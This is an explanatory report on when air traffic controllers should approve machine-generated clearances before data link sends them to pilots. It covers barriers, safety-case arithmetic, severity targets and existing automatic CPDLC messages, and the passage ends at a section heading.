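# When controllers must approve machine-generated air traffic instructions before pilots receive them

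## How an instruction reaches the cockpit and where a person can check it

Licensed air traffic controllers prevent collisions between aircraft and keep traffic moving in good order. They follow flights on screens fed by radar and tell pilots which level, route, heading or speed to fly. Computers have long helped them by displaying traffic and warning of aircraft on converging paths. Researchers have since written programs that work out the instruction itself. Many aircraft can now receive instructions as text, so such a program could in principle send its output straight to the cockpit. Whether a controller should have to approve the message first depends a good deal on what controllers and pilots already do with an instruction, and on which mistakes they can notice.

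### Clearances, sectors and the two controllers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) defines a clearance as an authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under conditions that a control unit specifies. It separately defines an instruction as requiring the pilot to take a specific action. "Climb to flight level 340" is both, and "clearance" is used here to cover both. (A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet, measured against a standard air pressure, so level 340 is roughly 34,000 feet.) The reliability of a clearance depends on the traffic information behind it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2023) tells pilots that a clearance is based on known traffic and serves to prevent collisions between known aircraft.

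A busy region has too many flights for one person to watch, so control centres divide their airspace into sectors, some of them stacked in layers. One controller or a small team works each sector on its own radio frequency, according to the FAA's *GEN 3.3 Air Traffic Services*, and crews change frequency as they move between sectors. According to *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, the number of sectors a centre needs depends on the size of the airspace, the expected traffic and the weather, and a controller's licence lists the sectors he or she may work.

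Every pair of aircraft in a sector must stay at least the separation minimum apart. In upper airspace this is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. According to FLYING magazine, American radar control uses 3 to 5 miles, depending on the facility. Either distance is enough alone, so one aircraft can cross directly above another with 1,000 feet between them. Controllers usually add a small buffer because winds, climb rates and pilots' reaction times are somewhat uncertain.

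Most sectors have two controllers. The executive controller talks to the aircraft, issues clearances and watches whether crews follow them. The planner controller works mainly by telephone, agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, and looks ahead for conflicts. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* describes the two as equals unless local procedures provide otherwise. According to de Rooij's *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), the executive has final authority at Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. The roles overlap more in American practice. Under the FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, both the controller on the radio and the associate beside them must ensure separation, both may initiate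 control instructions, and the team is jointly responsible for the sector, so a check "by the sector" can mean a check by either person.

### One climb, step by step

SKYbrary uses a climb to show how the planner and executive work together. Flight IVB995 is about to enter a sector at flight level 320, and its crew wants to cruise at 400. Before it arrives, the planner checks its route and finds two other flights in the way. ABC123 is already cruising at 400 and will leave the sector over the same point, so the planner sets 380 as the exit level for IVB995. DJK0905 will cross the route at 360, so the planner advises the executive to clear IVB995 only to 340 at first, 2,000 feet below the crossing aircraft.

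Software can catch an error even at this early stage. Medium-term conflict detection compares predicted flight paths up to 20 minutes ahead. SKYbrary's *Automation and ATM* lists other tools that test whether a planned exit level fits the standing agreement with the next sector. All of these tools need correct data about the aircraft. In American data link operations, the ground system checks its stored altitude against the one in the crew's first message. If the two differ, the controller has to verify the assigned altitude by voice.

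The executive now has a plan to accept, discuss or change, and a second person has seen the solution. Controllers call watching each other's work the four-eye principle. SKYbrary rates it a good barrier against hazards but adds that it is not, and formally cannot be, part of either controller's duties. It is also lost when one person works the sector alone. At Maastricht, the menu for choosing a level also helps the executive by highlighting unsafe choices and, on request, the flights that conflict with the intended clearance.

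IVB995 comes on the frequency and the executive controller clears it to flight level 340. If the clearance is given by voice, the crew must read the level back. The British text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) requires the controller to listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy immediately. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented but plausible timeline for a descent, in which the crew read the instruction back after 8 seconds and surveillance shows the aircraft descending after 20 seconds.

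The other route is controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC), which carries clearances, requests and replies as text. The executive controller selects the level, and the ground system sends the aircraft a message, called an uplink. The wording is standard, in this case "CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN" followed by the level. The crew read it on a cockpit display and reply with a downlink. WILCO, short for "will comply", accepts the clearance, and UNABLE refuses it. Both close the exchange, while STANDBY leaves it open.

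Sending an instruction as text removes the risk that the crew will mishear the flight level, but it also gives the controller one less chance to notice a mistake. In a spoken read-back the crew repeats the level, so a controller who meant 340 but said 380 may notice the error. A WILCO reply to a data link message does not include the level, and the regulation does not require a voice read-back of these messages unless the service provider asks for one.

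CPDLC is also slow. Controllers can expect a spoken reply within seconds, but a data link exchange can take up to several minutes, according to SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* (2024), so they may use it only where time is not critical. Only one exchange about an aircraft's vertical path may be open at a time, so controllers cannot send a second message to correct the first and have to make the correction by radio.

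The crew's reply is also a check. Pilots can judge whether the aircraft can make the climb at its present weight and whether the weather above is acceptable. They must tell the controller if a clearance is unsatisfactory, and the pilot in command remains the final authority over the aircraft. In the worked example, the executive sees several minutes into the climb that IVB995 is gaining height fast, and discusses with the planner whether it could continue to 380, through the level of DJK0905. Both think it could, but the executive asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep up that rate and issues the new clearance only after the pilot confirms that it can.

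While the aircraft climbs, the executive keeps scanning. Controllers try not to leave any aircraft unattended for more than a minute, and monitoring software alerts them when an aircraft deviates from its clearance. Suitably equipped aircraft also transmit the level the crew have selected, so the controller can compare it with the cleared level and catch a mistake before the aircraft climbs to the wrong height. Runge (2014), a controller at Maastricht, called this the biggest improvement of recent years.

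### Approval before sending, acceptance and monitoring

A computer could instead work out the climb. *Controller validation* means that a controller reviews and approves a machine-generated clearance before it goes to the aircraft. *Sector validation* is the narrower case in which the reviewer works in the sector responsible for that aircraft. Another reviewer, such as a planner who looks after several sectors or someone at another control unit, might not know that half a minute earlier the executive controller had cleared DJK0905 to descend.

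Approval differs from the later checks because it lets a controller stop a mistaken clearance before the pilot receives it. Suppose the computer clears IVB995 to flight level 380 when the safe level is 340, and the aircraft would climb at 1,000 feet a minute. A controller who reviews the message sees DJK0905 at 360 and rejects the clearance before IVB995 starts to climb.

Without that review, the message reaches a crew who asked for 400 and find 380 reasonable. They have little way of knowing about DJK0905. They might have overheard its clearances on a shared radio frequency, but de Rooij points out that data link removes this "party line". They reply WILCO and select 380. The selected level matches the cleared level in the ground system, so comparing the two raises no alarm.

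For the first two minutes, the climb looks the same as a correct one. IVB995 then passes 340 and, a minute later, 350, which puts it less than 1,000 feet below DJK0905. If the two aircraft are then within 5 miles of each other, they have lost separation. A controller with the original plan in mind could notice the error as IVB995 leaves 340 and would have about a minute to act by radio. Someone who had never formed a plan for this aircraft might not notice anything odd until later.

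The pilot's acceptance mainly tests whether the aircraft can carry out the clearance, and monitoring mainly tests whether it is doing so. Neither reliably shows whether the clearance was right for the surrounding traffic. Conflict detection software could check that, but if it relies on the same trajectory predictions as the computer that generated the clearance, it may well repeat the same error.

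Validation is still harder than comparing two numbers. In SKYbrary's example, the executive controller correctly cleared IVB995 to 380 a few minutes later, past the same crossing aircraft. The level was safe because of the climb rate and the crew's assurance that they could maintain it. A reviewer who sees only "climb 380" on a screen cannot tell whether the clearance is safe without knowing the climb rate assumed in the computer's calculation.

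Two further barriers remain if everyone misses the mistake. Short-term conflict alert projects each aircraft's current movement forward and warns the controller on screen around two minutes before two of them would come too close. Collision avoidance equipment on board works independently of the ground and, when a collision threatens, gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

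### Management by consent and management by exception

Under *management by consent*, the machine acts only after a person approves, while under *management by exception*, it acts unless a person intervenes. De Rooij takes both terms from earlier work by Billings and places them at successive steps in Europe's plan to automate air traffic control.

With consent, the computer displays the proposed climb to 340 but does not send it. The executive checks the crossing traffic, then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. The message is uplinked only after the executive accepts it, so it waits if the executive is busy with another aircraft. The delay is harmless for IVB995, which stays at 320 and reaches its preferred level later. It would matter more if the clearance were needed to get an aircraft out of a conflict.

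Management by exception can handle the same climb in more than one way. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces Sheridan's list of the forms that supervision of a machine can take. In one, the machine gives the supervisor a limited time to veto before it acts. For IVB995, the proposal might appear with a countdown of, say, 20 seconds and then be sent automatically unless the executive vetoes it. The executive can still check the message before it goes out, but the absence of a veto doesn't show whether they read it and agreed or were looking elsewhere. This falls short of controller validation, which requires an actual approval.

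Further down Sheridan's list, the machine acts first and informs the supervisor afterwards. The executive then learns of the climb instruction only after it has been sent, and can only monitor it or cancel it by radio. The standard wording for cancelling it is the call sign and "DISREGARD CPDLC CLIMB MESSAGE", followed by the corrected clearance. If the crew have already begun to climb, the executive has to find a level that the aircraft can safely fly to from its current position.

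Management by exception began as advice to business managers. In 1911 Frederick Taylor recommended that they read only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the unusual cases, and in the 1970s engineers applied the idea to people supervising machines. Dekker and Woods tested it in air traffic control by having working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers resolve a series of simulated incidents together. Early intervention was hard to justify and added to the controllers' workload, but if they waited for better evidence, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might be getting worse. The system in that study gave pilots more freedom to choose their own routes, so the result applies to a ground computer only by analogy, though the timing problem looks much the same.

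Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, in which traffic departs from what the controller expects, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the situation well. IVB995 climbing towards the level of DJK0905 may be no cause for concern if the computer has allowed for the crossing. To decide whether to step in, the executive needs some idea of what the computer will do next, and working that out can take as much attention as approving the clearance would have.

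Requiring consent takes up controllers' time, because they must stop and look at every proposal, including the correct ones. The question is which machine-generated clearances a controller must approve before pilots receive them, and what evidence would justify removing that check.

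## What a safety case for sending instructions unchecked has to show

An air traffic service provider that wants controllers to stop approving machine-generated clearances has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence has to cover that use. Evidence that a program can safely clear aircraft to their cruising level on a quiet night does not show that it can steer them around thunderstorms on a summer afternoon.

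### The argument and its premises

Written out step by step, the case for sending clearances unchecked runs roughly as follows.

1. The provider has defined where, when and for which clearances the program may act without approval.
2. Within that scope, analysts have identified the hazards, meaning the ways in which the program could endanger an aircraft.
3. Each hazard has a maximum tolerable rate, and a worse outcome has a lower one.
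4. The program makes hazardous errors rarely enough to stay within those rates.
5. The barriers that remain, such as monitoring, short-term conflict alert and collision avoidance on board, do not fail for the same reasons as the program.
6. If the program fails or traffic moves outside its scope, controllers can take over safely.

The safety case has to show all six, but strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a program backed by strong independent barriers can be allowed a higher error rate than one without them.

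A safety case has to define its scope first, because every later number depends on it. *SESAR Solution PJ10-02a* (2019), published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, assesses the safety of tools that warn controllers of conflicts and let them test solutions. It treats bad weather as an abnormal condition. When pilots leave their planned routes to avoid storm clouds, conflict detection based on those routes becomes useless, and controllers may have to switch it off. A program that sent clearances using the same predictions would have to stop before the storm arrived, and the safety case would have to explain who or what would stop it.

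Analysts look for hazards by asking how each function could go wrong. A conflict tool can miss a real conflict or warn of a false one. A program that sends clearances could also address the wrong aircraft, send a correct clearance too late, or contradict what the executive controller has just told the crew by radio. The SESAR Joint Undertaking noted a similar problem between two human controllers. If the planner may send clearances by data link, the planner and executive can end up unsure who has cleared what.

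### Severity classes and tolerable rates

The European scheme goes back to *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), an air traffic management (ATM) requirement from EUROCONTROL, which runs the Maastricht centre. It ranks effects in five classes: accidents (class 1), serious incidents (class 2), major incidents (class 3), significant incidents (class 4) and no immediate effect on safety (class 5). The class depends on control of the situation as well as distance. When two aircraft pass at less than half the separation minimum, the event is class 2 if neither crews nor controllers fully control the situation, and class 3 if they do and can recover.

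EUROCONTROL set a numerical limit only for class 1. Air traffic management may directly contribute to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, or 2.31 per 100 million flights. EUROCONTROL planned to set limits for the other classes once there was enough incident data. The class 1 limit covers air traffic management as a whole, so analysts have to divide it among everything that could go wrong. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a presentation about a scheme for several service providers, assumes 100 hazards per control unit. Dividing EUROCONTROL's limit equally among 100 hazards would allow each about 1.6 accidents per 10 billion flight hours.

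By 2019 the SESAR Joint Undertaking had numbers for every class of mid-air collision risk. The classes are based on the barriers described earlier. A hazard's severity depends on the last barrier it gets past, because that determines how much protection against a collision remains.

| Class | What happens | Maximum per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aircraft collide | 0.001 |
| 2a | Collision avoidance on board fails, and the aircraft miss by luck of geometry | 1 |
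| 2b | Collision avoidance on board prevents a near collision | 10 |
| 3 | Controllers prevent an imminent collision | 100 |
| 4a | The executive resolves a conflict that a crew or aircraft caused | 1,000 |
| 4b | The executive resolves a conflict left over from planning | 10,000 |
| 5 | Planning removes the conflict in advance | 100,000 |

These limits apply to a whole class. Analysts get the target for one hazard by dividing the class limit by the number of hazards they assume in that class, and again by a factor for circumstances such as the number of aircraft exposed. They assume 25 hazards in class 3 and the factor here is 2, so each hazard may occur at most 100 / (25 × 2) = 2 times per million flight hours. The same calculation for class 4b gives about 167.

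American practice also uses five severity levels but assigns them differently. The *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), the safety handbook of the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, lists them as minimal, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, with catastrophic meaning an accident with at least one death. Its examples use distance in feet and the time left to react. An encounter at 100 to 500 feet, with a high closing speed and late detection, is typically major. An encounter below 100 feet, where chance prevented the collision, is hazardous. Analysts determine severity first, then estimate likelihood by dividing the expected number of occurrences by the number of operations, flight hours or operating hours exposed to the hazard.

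Under the manual, analysts may count a safeguard as an existing control only if it is already in operation and has been shown to be effective, so a new automatic checker would not qualify at first. But the FAA prefers to eliminate a risk through design, then to add safety devices, then warnings, and only then to rely on procedures and training. A rule that a controller must approve every message looks like a procedure, so a supporter of automation could argue that it belongs at the bottom of that list, though this argument works only if the replacement removes the risk.

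### Hazards in a published assessment

The following rows come from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's hazard tables, in simplified wording. All concern tools that advise a controller and send nothing to aircraft.

| Hazard | What limits the effect | Class | Target per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's tool misleads the planner, who fails to act | The executive's tool detects the conflict later; both controllers watch the traffic | 4b | 167 |
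| The executive's tool misleads the executive into missing a conflict | The executive sees it on the radar; short-term conflict alert | 3 | 2 |
| The executive's tool makes spurious proposals, and the executive misses a conflict | The executive double-checks the proposal; conflict detection; alerts on the ground and on board | 3 | 2 |
| The executive's tool fails, and the executive knows it | Work without the tool and reduce traffic; alerts on the ground and on board | 3 | 2 |
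| The executive misreads a tool that works correctly | Training; the planner questions the decision; monitoring | 4b | 167 |
| The deviation monitor gives a false alarm | At worst, the executive stops trusting it and resolves a real conflict late | 4a | 17 |

Many entries in the second column amount to a controller noticing something. For false conflicts, the assessment explicitly assumes that the controller spots the tool's malfunction and corrects it, so the only effect is extra workload. That assumption is reasonable for an advisory tool, but it cannot be applied to a program that sends its own clearances.

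In the third row, the program sends a bad proposal to the aircraft without an executive checking it first. Short-term conflict alert might still warn someone in time, which would keep the hazard in class 3. If the alert relies on the same faulty data, collision avoidance on board may be the last barrier left, and the hazard moves to class 2b. Under the same formula, with the 10 hazards that the scheme assumes for that class, the target for the same software becomes 10 / (10 × 2) = 0.5 per million flight hours, which is four times as strict.

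*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) assesses software that listens to controllers and pilots, highlights the aircraft concerned and enters spoken clearances on the controller's screen. At a workshop, three controllers, designers and safety experts considered eight hazards, including a wrong clearance on the screen and a clearance entered against the wrong aircraft. They put all eight in the class with no immediate effect on safety. That rating depended on the controller giving the clearance by radio, because the crew would follow what they had heard, whatever the software entered.

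In the trial with twelve controllers, the software's entries took effect after ten seconds unless the controller rejected or corrected them. Controllers corrected only about half of the failed entries. Even so, 219 of 6,400 clearances ended up wrong on the screen, compared with 617 of 6,320 that were wrong or missing when controllers entered everything by mouse. That is a good result for a record of what someone has already said. If the same entries had gone to the cockpit as clearances, the workshop could hardly have rated the errors as harmless.

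### When checking does more good than harm

A simple model helps to compare sending clearances with and without approval. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed clearance is hazardous, and *d* the chance that the controller catches a hazardous clearance before it is sent. Let *h* be the harm that checking adds per proposal, on the same scale as *p*. Checking can hold a clearance in the queue until it is too late to resolve a conflict. The controller may also reject a safe proposal and substitute a worse one, or miss something elsewhere in the sector while reading the message. If checking creates a hazardous situation once in 50,000 proposals, *h* is 20 per million.

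Validation changes the risk per proposal from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*) + *h*, because the hazardous proposals that the controller misses still go out and checking adds its own harm. Validation therefore reduces risk only if *p* × *d* is greater than *h*.

In a purely illustrative case, an immature program makes 1,000 hazardous proposals per million, and the controller catches 80 per cent of them. If *h* is 20 per million, validation leaves 200 missed errors and adds 20 hazardous situations. The total falls from 1,000 to 220, so validation is clearly worth having.

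Now suppose that a much better program makes 10 hazardous proposals per million, that controllers catch only half of them because they almost never see an error, and that *h* is still 20. Validation leaves 5 errors and adds 20 hazardous situations, so the total rises from 10 to 25. At this detection rate, validation would reduce the total only if the program made more than 40 hazardous proposals per million.

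Even when a controller's check makes a program's clearances less safe, the program may not be safe enough to send them unchecked. If each flight hour involved one such clearance and 10 per million were hazardous, the rate would be five times the target of 2 per million flight hours for a class 3 hazard. The provider would then have to improve the program, narrow its scope or leave the task to controllers.

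The model's averages also combine very different cases. A route shortcut through empty airspace and a climb through crossing traffic have very different values of *p*, so a provider should calculate them separately. In a busy sector, *d* probably falls because the controller has less time to look, while *h* rises. Experiments can estimate *d*, but *h* is harder to measure because its effects may involve a different aircraft several minutes later. If an argument for removing the check depends on a large *h*, it needs evidence that *h* is large.

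### When controller and machine make the same mistake

The value of *d* depends on what the controller can see that the program cannot. If bad reasoning leads the program to propose 380 for IVB995, the controller can still see DJK0905 crossing at 360 and reject the climb, as in the earlier example. But if faulty surveillance data put DJK0905 at 300, the program finds the climb clear, and the controller, who sees the same wrong height on the screen, agrees.

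*Examples of Functional Hazard Assessment*, written for European safety analysts, describes such cases at airports in poor visibility. If the surveillance system swaps the identities of two aircraft and nobody notices, the controller uses the labels "in good faith" and may well instruct the wrong aircraft. This failure is rated class 2. Undetected errors in the function that notifies controllers of key events, such as a landing, are rated the less severe class 4. The controller may still issue a wrong instruction, but correct surveillance, alerts and pilots' reports can still be used to correct it.

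This means that *d* can fall as a program improves, even if controllers remain just as careful. Suppose, again for illustration, that controllers catch 90 per cent of reasoning errors but only 5 per cent of errors from shared data. If four in five hazardous proposals come from bad reasoning, *d* is 0.73. If the developers then fix most of the reasoning errors, so that four in five of the remaining hazardous proposals come from shared data, *d* falls to 0.22. A detection rate measured with an early version may therefore be far too high for a later one.

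The same difficulty affects every other barrier. If two barriers each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a shared cause disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together at least ten times as often as that. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if one barrier's failure does not make the other's more likely.

A provider has to trace what each barrier depends on, because one failure can affect several barriers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's list of abnormal conditions includes two examples. If surveillance fails completely, the executive controller's conflict tool and short-term conflict alert both degrade, while medium-term detection keeps working from flight plans. If the flight data system fails, the medium-term and executive tools may both fail, but the radar picture should remain for as long as possible.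 Whether two tools count as separate barriers can therefore depend on which system has failed.

Separate computers can still fail together if they receive the same wrong wind forecast. Onboard collision avoidance works without the ground system, but it needs the other aircraft's transponder, the device that replies to radar with identity and height. If the transponder reports the wrong height, it can cause errors in both systems at once. Human checks can also share a cause of failure. The executive controller who approves a clearance also monitors the climb, so a misunderstanding during approval can easily persist during monitoring.

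### Taking the traffic back

Controllers can take over from a failed program only if they know that it has failed. The *Examples of Functional Hazard Assessment* include messages that pass flight details from one control centre to the next. If the receiving computer recognises a message as corrupt, it sends no acknowledgement and the controller uses the telephone instead, which is a class 4 event. If nobody detects the corruption, the aircraft enters the next sector with the wrong details, which is a more serious class 2 event. A program that stops with an alarm is much easier to defend in a safety case than one that keeps sending plausible but wrong clearances.

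Controllers also need to be able to handle the traffic they take over when automation fails. If the executive controller's conflict tool fails, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's remedy is to work without it and reduce the flow through the sector. That limits how many aircraft enter later but doesn't remove those already inside. If the provider has used automation to put more flights through a sector than one team could manage without it, the team has to take over all of them when it fails. The safety case has to either limit traffic to what the team can manage unaided or show that the program can keep aircraft apart until enough of them have left.

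Third, the controller needs to know the situation. A controller who has not approved each clearance must reconstruct the program's plan, including commitments not yet carried out, such as a further climb after a crossing. The assessment's worst case is a total loss of surveillance. Controllers would immediately fall back on 500 feet of vertical separation, half the normal minimum, until they could establish wider spacing from flight plans and pilots' reports. They can do this only if they remember the traffic well enough.

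### How many flights without a failure

A program that handles *n* flights without a failure probably has a low failure rate, but the rate need not be zero. If the rate is *q*, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is the *q* that makes this chance 5 per cent. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a hundred flights without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A single failure in *n* flights would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*.

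Maastricht makes a good test of how far this goes, since few centres have more traffic in the upper airspace. The centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 and recorded no significant safety events, according to EUROCONTROL (2026). Imagine that a program had cleared all of them without a single error. The 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate would be 3 / 1,829,242, or about 1.6 per million flights. (The real record is no evidence about such a program, because controllers were in charge, and "no significant safety events" is a weaker claim than no errors.)

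EUROCONTROL's limit for all of air traffic management is 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights. To show that a program meets this limit by counting accident-free flights alone, Maastricht would need about 130 million of them, which would take 71 years at 2025 traffic levels. Even that standard would allow one program as many accidents as the limit permits for all of air traffic management.

Targets for individual hazards are easier to verify. Showing that a system meets a limit of 2 failures per million flight hours requires 1.5 million flight hours without a failure. Assuming each flight spends half an hour in Maastricht's airspace, the centre would reach that total in about 20 months.

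A provider can use a bound on hazardous errors to bound accidents if independent barriers stop a known share of those errors. If the later barriers stop 99 of every 100, a bound of 1.6 errors per million flights becomes 1.6 accidents per 100 million flights, just inside EUROCONTROL's limit. The provider then needs one year of flying instead of 71, but its argument also depends on the barriers being that effective. If a shared fault lets through one error in ten instead of one in 100, the accident bound is ten times higher and the argument fails.

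The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the flights resemble future ones, that failures do not come in clusters and that someone notices each failure. A year of flights without a volcanic ash cloud does not show how the system would handle one. A substantial software update also weakens the record, because the earlier flights tested a different program. The FAA warns against assuming that something will not happen because it has not happened before, and tells analysts to use modelling for hazards too rare to provide useful statistics.

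### Shadow mode, simulation and proof

In shadow mode, the program receives live traffic data and works out clearances, but none of them reach an aircraft. Analysts record each proposal and compare it with what the controller did. Shadow mode tests the program on real weather, late flight plans and unusual requests that a designer might not think of, at almost no risk. When the program and the controller choose the same clearance at the same time, analysts can also see from the flight how that clearance turned out.

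When the program and the controller disagree, shadow mode doesn't show how the program's instruction would have turned out. If the program proposes level 380 for IVB995 and the controller clears it to 340, the aircraft stops at 340. Analysts then have to calculate whether the climb to 380 would have worked, perhaps using the same predictions, with the same errors, as the program. The program's later proposals are also based on traffic that the controller has arranged, so an error that would build up over several of its own decisions may never appear. Shadow mode also doesn't test how controllers take over from the program, because they never hand control to it.

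Simulation lets the program's clearances take effect. Analysts can repeat the same crossing with a thousand different climb rates, or fail the radar at the worst moment, and real controllers can practise taking over. Researchers can start before the program exists. *Following the Yellow Brick Road to safer human-machine collaboration in airspace management* (2024), published by CANSO, the air navigation industry's association, describes a project in which the British provider NATS and the University of York had a hidden person play the part of an automated tool. This method can show early on how users respond to a tool's proposals, but not how often the finished software will be wrong.

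The main objection to simulation is that it contains only what its builders put in. A computer can run 130 million simulated flights without waiting 71 years, but the 3/*n* bound then applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. If simulated pilots never misread a message and simulated radar never swaps two labels, no number of runs will show what happens after those errors. Recorded radar tracks make the traffic more realistic, but they also contain few rare combinations of faults.

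In a formal proof, a mathematician or a proof-checking program shows that the software has a stated property for every input that meets stated assumptions, rather than for a sample of inputs. The property might be that the software never sends a climb instruction if any permitted climb rate would bring the aircraft within both 5 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of another. Developers can prove the property for only a small, separate checker that blocks any unsafe clearances a complicated program proposes.

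The main objection to a proof is that its assumptions may be false. Even a flawless checker can approve a dangerous climb if a transponder reports the wrong height, an aircraft climbs more slowly than the assumed minimum, or another aircraft is missing from the data. But a proof states its assumptions explicitly, and shadow mode can measure how often they fail in live traffic. Slow climbs and missing data are far more common than collisions, so a few months of traffic may be enough to estimate their rates.

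## Data link messages that ground systems already send or answer on their own

Ground computers already send some text messages to aircraft without a controller's approval. A plausible explanation is that an error in these messages would be mild, easy to notice or easy to reverse. American procedures are useful for testing this explanation because they specify what the controller does with each kind of message.

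### Which messages wait for a controller

The FAA's *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, part of the agency's instructions to controllers, sets the general rule that the sector team is responsible for sending and answering CPDLC messages. The exceptions appear in two guides for flight crews, the Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025) and L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026). L3Harris, the FAA's data link contractor, warns pilots that some messages "may be system-generated without the controller's knowledge".

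| Message | What the ground system does | Must a controller act first? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of a new data link connection | Writes and sends it | No |
| Notice that data link is not in use | Writes and sends it | No |
| Refusal of a request it does not support | Writes and sends it | No |
| Altimeter setting with a new altitude | Looks it up and attaches it | Only to send the altitude |
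| Altimeter setting after a transfer without a radio call | Looks it up and sends it | No, but the function is switched off |
| Transfer to the next frequency | Prepares it | Yes |
| Departure clearance | Drafts it, and sends it after approval | Yes |
| Climb, descent or new route | Completes the wording | Yes |

The connection message is the simplest case. When an aircraft connects in flight, the system sends the crew a request to confirm that they are in contact with KUSA, the data link address for the continental United States. If the crew does not answer after three attempts, the system ends the connection. The crew can still use the radio, and the flight path does not change.

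The system also completes messages that a controller has chosen. If the controller clears an aircraft direct to a point on its route, the system adds that the rest of the route is unchanged. When a new route starts at a later point and includes no arrival procedure, the system also changes the message type so that the aircraft's flight computer does not keep the arrival from an earlier route.

In these cases the controller approves the route and the software determines how it is encoded. An encoding error could send the aircraft somewhere the controller did not intend. Most route changes therefore also include the new part of the route as plain text, and crews call by radio if the text differs from the route they have loaded.

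### Altimeter settings, frequencies and departure clearances

When a controller in the United States sends an altitude below 18,000 feet by data link, the ground system looks up the air pressure at a nearby station and attaches it. The controller chooses the altitude but does not separately approve the pressure setting. Altimeters work out height from air pressure, so crews below 18,000 feet set them to the local pressure so that everyone measures height in the same way. If the pressure reading is more than an hour old, the system adds a warning. If the system fails to supply a setting, the controller has to issue one.

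As responsibility for an aircraft passes to the next sector, the system prepares a message with the new frequency. The controller selects the message, changes the frequency if necessary and decides when to send it. The system blocks the transfer if the crew have not yet answered an earlier instruction, or if the controller has not acknowledged an emergency message. Once the crew reply WILCO, the system gives the next sector control of the data link.

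The timing of a transfer matters because the first controller then loses direct contact with the crew. The FAA therefore tells controllers not to transfer an aircraft while a clearance that would change its path is still open, unless they have coordinated this with the next sector. A computer can look up the right frequency, but the controller may have a reason to keep the aircraft for another minute.

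Departure clearances are the most similar to the machine-generated instructions this report covers. A computer drafts each clearance from the airline's flight plan, including the route, altitudes, transponder code and departure frequency. A controller at the airport reviews the draft, adds local details such as the departure procedure, and approves or revises it. The system then sends the clearance automatically once the aircraft has connected, which can happen as early as 30 minutes before the planned departure. The controller may therefore approve a clearance before the aircraft connects, but the system never sends one without that approval.

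The controller's review can miss a clearance based on the wrong flight plan. L3Harris warns that an airline could receive an invalid clearance if it files several flight plans for one departure. If the computer drafts a clearance from an outdated plan, the draft will match that plan when the controller compares them. The crew are more likely to notice the error because they know which route they prepared, and they are still on the ground with time to ask.

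Approval also cannot ensure that the crew fly the clearance correctly. *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), a collection of reports from ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation staff, includes a flight to Teterboro, near New York, that received its departure clearance by data link. The aircraft overshot its assigned altitude and came into conflict with other traffic. The entry also lists the panel pilots use to select altitudes, so the cause may have been in the cockpit rather than in the message.

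### The initial contact check

After a frequency change, the crew normally call the new controller and state their altitude, and the controller compares it with the altitude shown on their screen. The FAA has designed a text version of this exchange, the initial contact check, which it calls a "safety validation transaction". The FAA's public description reads as if the check were already running, but in February 2025 the Data Communications Implementation Team listed it as disabled at every facility, and in May 2026 L3Harris still described it as planned.

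1. The controller of the next sector chooses how aircraft will transfer into it. CONTACT requires the crew to call on the new frequency, while MONITOR requires them only to listen.
2. If the choice is MONITOR, the current controller sends the new frequency together with the request CONFIRM ASSIGNED ALTITUDE.
3. The crew change frequency and reply WILCO. The ground system marks the aircraft as being on the new frequency and, if its assigned altitude is below 18,000 feet, automatically sends an altimeter setting.
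4. The crew send a report of their assigned altitude. Some aircraft fill in the number from their own computers.
5. The ground system compares the report with the assigned altitude it has stored.
6. If the two differ, or no report arrives in time, the system alerts the controller, who must verify the altitude by voice and acknowledge the alert.

Suppose the controller has cleared IVB995 to flight level 340, but the crew believe they are cleared to 380. They report 380, which doesn't match the stored value of 340, so the controller calls them. This check is useful for catching misunderstandings, but it cannot replace controller validation because a flight wrongly cleared to 380 would still produce a match. The comparison of selected and cleared levels has the same limitation.

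The check can also miss a crew listening to the wrong radio frequency, because the altitude report travels by data link and can still match. A crew told to CONTACT would notice the mistake when nobody answered their call, but a crew told to MONITOR expects silence, so the mistake might stay hidden until the controller needed to speak to them urgently.

Controllers can use parts of the procedure without running the full check. They can send CONFIRM ASSIGNED ALTITUDE without the other messages, and the system compares the answer in the same way. They can also use MONITOR only to move an aircraft between two frequencies that the same controller is working.

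### Pilots' requests

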